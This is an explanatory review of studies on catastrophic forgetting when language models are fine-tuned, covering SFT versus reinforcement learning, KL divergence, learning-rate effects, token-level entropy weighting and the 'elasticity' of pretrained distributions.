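Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT responses came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction following.

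Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task with almost no loss on other tasks, while SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses. The trade-off was sharpest for mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model showed the same trade-off after SFT on chemistry.

The paper's "base model" is Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which was already an assistant. These runs therefore show what an assistant loses when trained on a narrow task, which may differ from what a pretrained model loses when it becomes an assistant.

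Comparing possible predictors of forgetting took hundreds of training runs, so the researchers used a small three-layer network as a substitute for a language model. They pretrained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

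The best predictor of forgetting was KL(start‖tuned), the divergence from the starting model to the tuned one, averaged over inputs from the new task. This direction gives heavy weight to responses that training has made rare. A quadratic curve in this quantity fit forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The opposite direction did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of change in the weights reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of change in the activations 0.52 to 0.55. In the language models, the R² for KL(start‖tuned) was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

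A correlation like this could arise because more aggressive training increases both KL divergence and forgetting. An experiment that changed the target of SFT provides better evidence. It used an "oracle" set of labels for the digits, which is always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the starting network. Constructing this set is pure selection, since it removes the wrong labels and keeps the right ones in their original proportions.

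Suppose, for example, that the network gives each even label a probability of 0.18 for a picture of a 4, and each odd label 0.02. Three ways of labelling even digits, all perfectly accurate, then have very different costs in KL(tuned‖start):

| Labels used for even digits | Selection cost, nats | Reshaping cost, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle: all five, in their original proportions | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0 or 4, half the time each | 0.11 | 0.92 |
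| Always 0 | 0.11 | 1.61 |

The probabilities are invented, but the labelling schemes are the ones in the experiment. SFT on the oracle labels, which only selected among answers the network already gave, preserved more of its skill with clothing than reinforcement learning did. So in this small network, the damage came from SFT's target distribution. In a further test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off, which supports this explanation.

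Reinforcement learning may stay close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own samples. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that when rewards are simply right or wrong, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct distribution nearest to the starting one, under conditions that neural networks do not strictly meet. They also tested two methods between reinforcement learning and SFT on the chemistry questions. One samples from the current model, discards wrong answers and does SFT on the rest, and it behaved like GRPO. The other, which also learns from wrong answers but trains only on text from other sources, behaved like SFT.

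### Training on a model's own responses

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 assistants. They generated the SFT responses with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and filtered them for correctness. The table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

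| Model and method | General knowledge | Formatting instructions | Number puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

These GRPO runs included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except when the Llama models learned formatting instructions. A simpler reinforcement learning method, without GRPO's comparison between responses, learned less but forgot little in most cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection against forgetting comes from *on-policy training*, or training on responses sampled from the model being trained.

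One of their results seems to conflict with the oracle experiment. In a variant called Self-SFT, the starting model writes five responses to each prompt, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on them for two passes. With unlimited samples, this would also be pure selection. Yet after Self-SFT on general-knowledge questions, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than it lost after SFT on the large model's responses.

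A likely explanation is that five samples are far too few. A digit has only ten possible labels, so a modest number of samples represents their proportions well, but a paragraph can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Training repeatedly on five of them makes those exact responses more probable and equally good ones less probable, as Ren observed in ordinary SFT. In the same study, SFT reached comparable or higher accuracy with little or no forgetting when the model wrote new responses at the start of each pass, which fits this explanation.

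### Where the KL relation breaks down

Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL(start‖tuned) predicted forgetting in their own runs, and found a correlation of only 0.52. GRPO always had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But when they compared two kinds of SFT across two models and three tasks, the kind with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six comparisons.

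The differences between tasks are larger still. One Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on general knowledge, with a divergence of only 3.0, while a Llama model trained on number puzzles with GRPO lost none despite a divergence of 70.6. The researchers estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the irregularity, but probably not a difference this large.

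The kernel, or overlap between the gradients of two prompts, gives a reason to expect such exceptions. Within one task and one model, the overlap may stay similar from run to run, so a larger change on the new task comes with a larger change elsewhere. A different task, or different wording in the responses, can change the overlap, and then the same divergence causes a different amount of forgetting.

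In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and identified its *circuit*, the set of attention heads that affects its answers. An attention head is a small unit that moves information between positions in the text. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit included about 52% of them, and the reinforcement learning model's included about 68%.

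This is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it first appears. The researchers measured KL on the old tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* bases its prediction on KL on the new one. The reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so it may have repaired some of the damage. Each circuit contained about half of the model's heads, so chance alone would give an overlap of 46% for SFT and 51% for reinforcement learning. The circuits also came from chemistry questions, so they are indirect evidence about the other abilities the study tested.

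Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. SFT on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model lowered Gemma's scores on every task outside mathematics. Qwen's scores also fell on many of these tasks, but they rose on some tests of knowledge and planning.

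Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen degraded less because its teacher came from the same family. In their theoretical model, SFT keeps only the solution strategies that appear in the examples, while reinforcement learning keeps all strategies that work across the training problems, in their original proportions. The Qwen run is one of the few here that starts from a pretrained base model. However, SFT used 50 times the learning rate of reinforcement learning, which makes the two methods hard to compare.

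### How much depends on the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, showed that how much a model forgets can depend on training settings such as learning rate and batch size. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and measured nine earlier abilities. An SFT run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches than another scored 1.03 points less on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on the old ones.

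They also repeated the case from *Retaining by Doing* in which SFT caused the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT improved more on the new task than it had with the original settings, matched GRPO on that task and caused essentially no forgetting. The heavy forgetting in the earlier study was therefore not an inevitable result of training on another model's responses.

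The researchers then tuned SFT and an on-policy alternative, *self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT), equally carefully. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer to a prompt. A slowly updated copy of the model, which can also see the example response, assigns probabilities to each next token, and training moves the model toward those probabilities. For both methods, Joshi and colleagues chose the settings with the best sum of gain and retention:

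| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | SDFT gain | SDFT loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On two of the three tasks, SFT did about as well as SDFT. On the bar exam, SDFT's on-policy training had a clear advantage. With losses elsewhere limited to 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. But with either method, choosing settings by the new task alone could worsen the losses elsewhere. For SFT on chemistry, it raised the gain by 2.2 points and the loss elsewhere by 7.1.

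This undermines the claim that SFT causes forgetting mainly because it is off-policy, but not the KL relation, because a lower learning rate may work by keeping the tuned model closer to its starting distribution. However, Joshi and colleagues found that neither the size of the weight change nor the loss on the new task usefully predicted severe forgetting.

### The tokens that do the damage

An average over whole responses can hide which tokens cause the damage. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute most of it to *confident conflicts*, tokens where the model strongly expects one token but the training example contains another. In their illustration, a model is shown a ball labeled "truncated icosahedron". Such tokens are common in SFT data but rare in text the model generates.

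The researchers excluded from the loss every token that fell in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting, although the model also learned the new task less well. They then tried a gentler version, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's entropy at that position, scaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1. They trained three assistants on 19,000 mathematics solutions by a much larger model:

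| Model | General tests before training | General tests, SFT | General tests, entropy-weighted | Mathematics, SFT | Mathematics, entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| GLM4 9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 39.4 |

Entropy weighting prevented most of the forgetting in the two Qwen models but only about a third of it in GLM4. A rival method, which weights each token by its probability alone, caused more forgetting than plain SFT in two of the three models. The model's confidence seems to matter as well as the token's low probability.

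Diao and colleagues explain the damage by the size of the gradient, but at the logits the gradient is only modestly larger when the model strongly favors one other token than when it spreads probability over many. If the example's token has a probability of 0.001 and a single competitor has 0.99, the gradient has a length of 1.41. If 999 competitors have 0.001 each, the length is 1.00. The two cases differ much more in how far training has to move the logits before the example's token is as likely as its strongest competitor. The gap is 6.9 with one dominant competitor and zero with many equal ones. With a dominant competitor, the model therefore needs many updates in the same direction, and each can also change its outputs on other prompts.

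The study also tested a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, the remedy that the KL relation suggests. The penalty reduced forgetting in Qwen3 4B from 4.6 to 1.5 points. In Qwen2.5 32B, forgetting rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.9 points, and the mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 53.6. Forgetting in GLM4 was about the same with or without the penalty. The paper's own method may have been better tuned than the penalty, but a KL penalty evidently does not guarantee retention.

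Training data may contradict a model's confident predictions less often when a base model is turned into an assistant than when an assistant is taught a specialist's solutions. In the nudging experiments by Fei and colleagues, tuning mostly changed tokens at positions where the base model was uncertain. If that holds generally, results from narrow training overstate how much a base model loses in a short SFT run on ordinary conversations.

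### Elasticity

If the pretrained distribution survives fine-tuning, later training might bring it back quickly. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that language models are *elastic*, meaning they resist being moved from their pretrained distribution and spring back towards it when further training disturbs them. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data. When the model is trained on a small new dataset, how well it compresses each older dataset changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned behaviour would change about 1,000 times as fast as the pretrained behaviour.

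The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular distribution and that the model is trained on all the datasets together. In practice, SFT comes after pretraining, uses its own learning rate and may stop early, so the result is more of an analogy than a prediction about a real training run.

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and had each write responses. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though a few differences were below 0.001. They conclude that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. But cross-entropy loss includes the entropy of the training text, so the loss may have been lower only because the earlier checkpoints' responses were easier to predict.

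In their second test, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The share of the models' reviews that were positive fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It fell faster and ended up lower in models trained on more positive reviews. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

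The toy gate with one logit reproduces part of this result without any pull toward pretraining. Suppose that the gate chooses between positive and negative reviews and starts at an even chance:

| Probability of a positive review after training | Time to reach it from 0.5 | Time to return to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,005 | 7.9 |

Forward training slows down as the gradient shrinks. When reverse training begins, the model assigns almost no probability to the first negative review, so the gradient is near its maximum. Undoing about 48 times as much forward training takes only twice as much reverse training. The fall also levels off as the model begins to fit the negative reviews. One would therefore expect cross-entropy loss to produce a quick reversal, whichever state came first.

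The gate cannot explain why models with more positive training ended up lower, or why model size and pretraining mattered. Those findings are better evidence for something like elasticity. But training on negative reviews pushes a model toward writing them, so a falling share of positive reviews doesn't show that the rest of its distribution has returned to where it was before fine-tuning.

### What remains after a reversal

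Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked for traces of the first training stage after a reversal. They track the total probability S that a model's response falls inside a chosen set, such as positive reviews. Let h again be the chance that a partial text will end up inside the set. Let P₊ be the next-token distribution among the continuations that do, and P₋ the distribution among those that do not. For a small change Δz in the logits,

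ΔS ≈ average over partial texts of h(1 − h) · (P₊ − P₋) · Δz

S moves quickly when training makes tokens more likely that are typical of one group but not the other. Two models can have the same S but different P₊ and P₋, so the same training can move them at different speeds. In the terms used earlier, reverse training can undo the selection of a region but leave some of the reshaping inside it.

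Suppose two models each write a positive review half the time. The first spreads its positive reviews evenly over 100 openings. The second was trained on positive reviews and then on negative ones, and it spreads its positive reviews evenly over only the ten openings from its first dataset. Each of those ten openings is ten times as probable in the second model, so it has less to relearn.

The experiments started from pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B and used only SFT, beginning with a short round of training on general instructions. In the film-review test, the models were trained on reviews of one sentiment, then the opposite one, then the first again. The third stage began from checkpoints whose scores were as close as possible to the pretrained baseline. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models learned in the third. This held whether the first sentiment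 was positive or negative, and in tests of other behaviours.

Huang and colleagues report that the first stage left a residue at these matched checkpoints, and that the residue depended on how long that stage lasted. Full elasticity would have left none. A model can therefore return to its old score without returning to its old distribution. They did not measure the theoretical quantities directly, because these are too large to compute for a real network, so the relearning speeds are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it.

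A few steps of benign training also removed most of the misalignment from models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. In separate tests, behaviour learned from varied examples persisted better through later training than behaviour learned from a fixed template.

### Lowered, dormant or lost

A lower test score after fine-tuning can mean three things about the ability being tested. The model may be less likely to use the ability but still show it when given a suitable prompt. Prompting may fail to bring the ability out even though a little retraining would restore it. Or the weights may no longer contain the ability.

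Much of the forgetting in these experiments could come from the model learning to respond in the wrong way, with its knowledge still intact. In the runs by Joshi and colleagues, most of the loss was on tests where a model has to write something, such as code, a solution or a response to a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense stayed fairly stable. This pattern fits the explanation, but the tests cover different abilities, so Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats. Chen and colleagues cite work by Kotha and colleagues in which a carefully chosen prompt recovered forgotten abilities, apparently because the tuned model had been misidentifying the task.

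The most dramatic result in *Retaining by Doing* is ambiguous. After SFT on number puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on general chat requests fell from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO it was 42.0%. The SFT model might have forgotten how to hold a conversation, or it might have begun treating every request as a puzzle, much as models trained on chess answered almost every prompt with a chess game.

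Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. SFT had therefore changed more than the model's response format. This does not establish that the model lost any ability, because later layers can sometimes compensate for a changed representation.

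To identify the second outcome, researchers must try good prompts, then retrain the model briefly and compare it with one that never had the ability. The film-review experiment comes close to this design, because it varied the length of the first stage and matched the scores before relearning began. Chen and colleagues also cite two studies in which a small amount of retraining restored forgotten behaviour.

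The amount of information in the retraining data matters too, as it did for short programs. If 20 French sentences restore a model's ability to translate thousands of others, the weights must still have contained most of the language. But if a model has forgotten a composer's date of birth, retraining it on that date can't show whether the weights still contained it, because the training data supplies the answer. It would be better to retrain the model on some of the forgotten dates and test it on the others. If it still got those wrong under every prompt, and relearned them no faster than a model that had never seen them, that would be good evidence that the information was lost.
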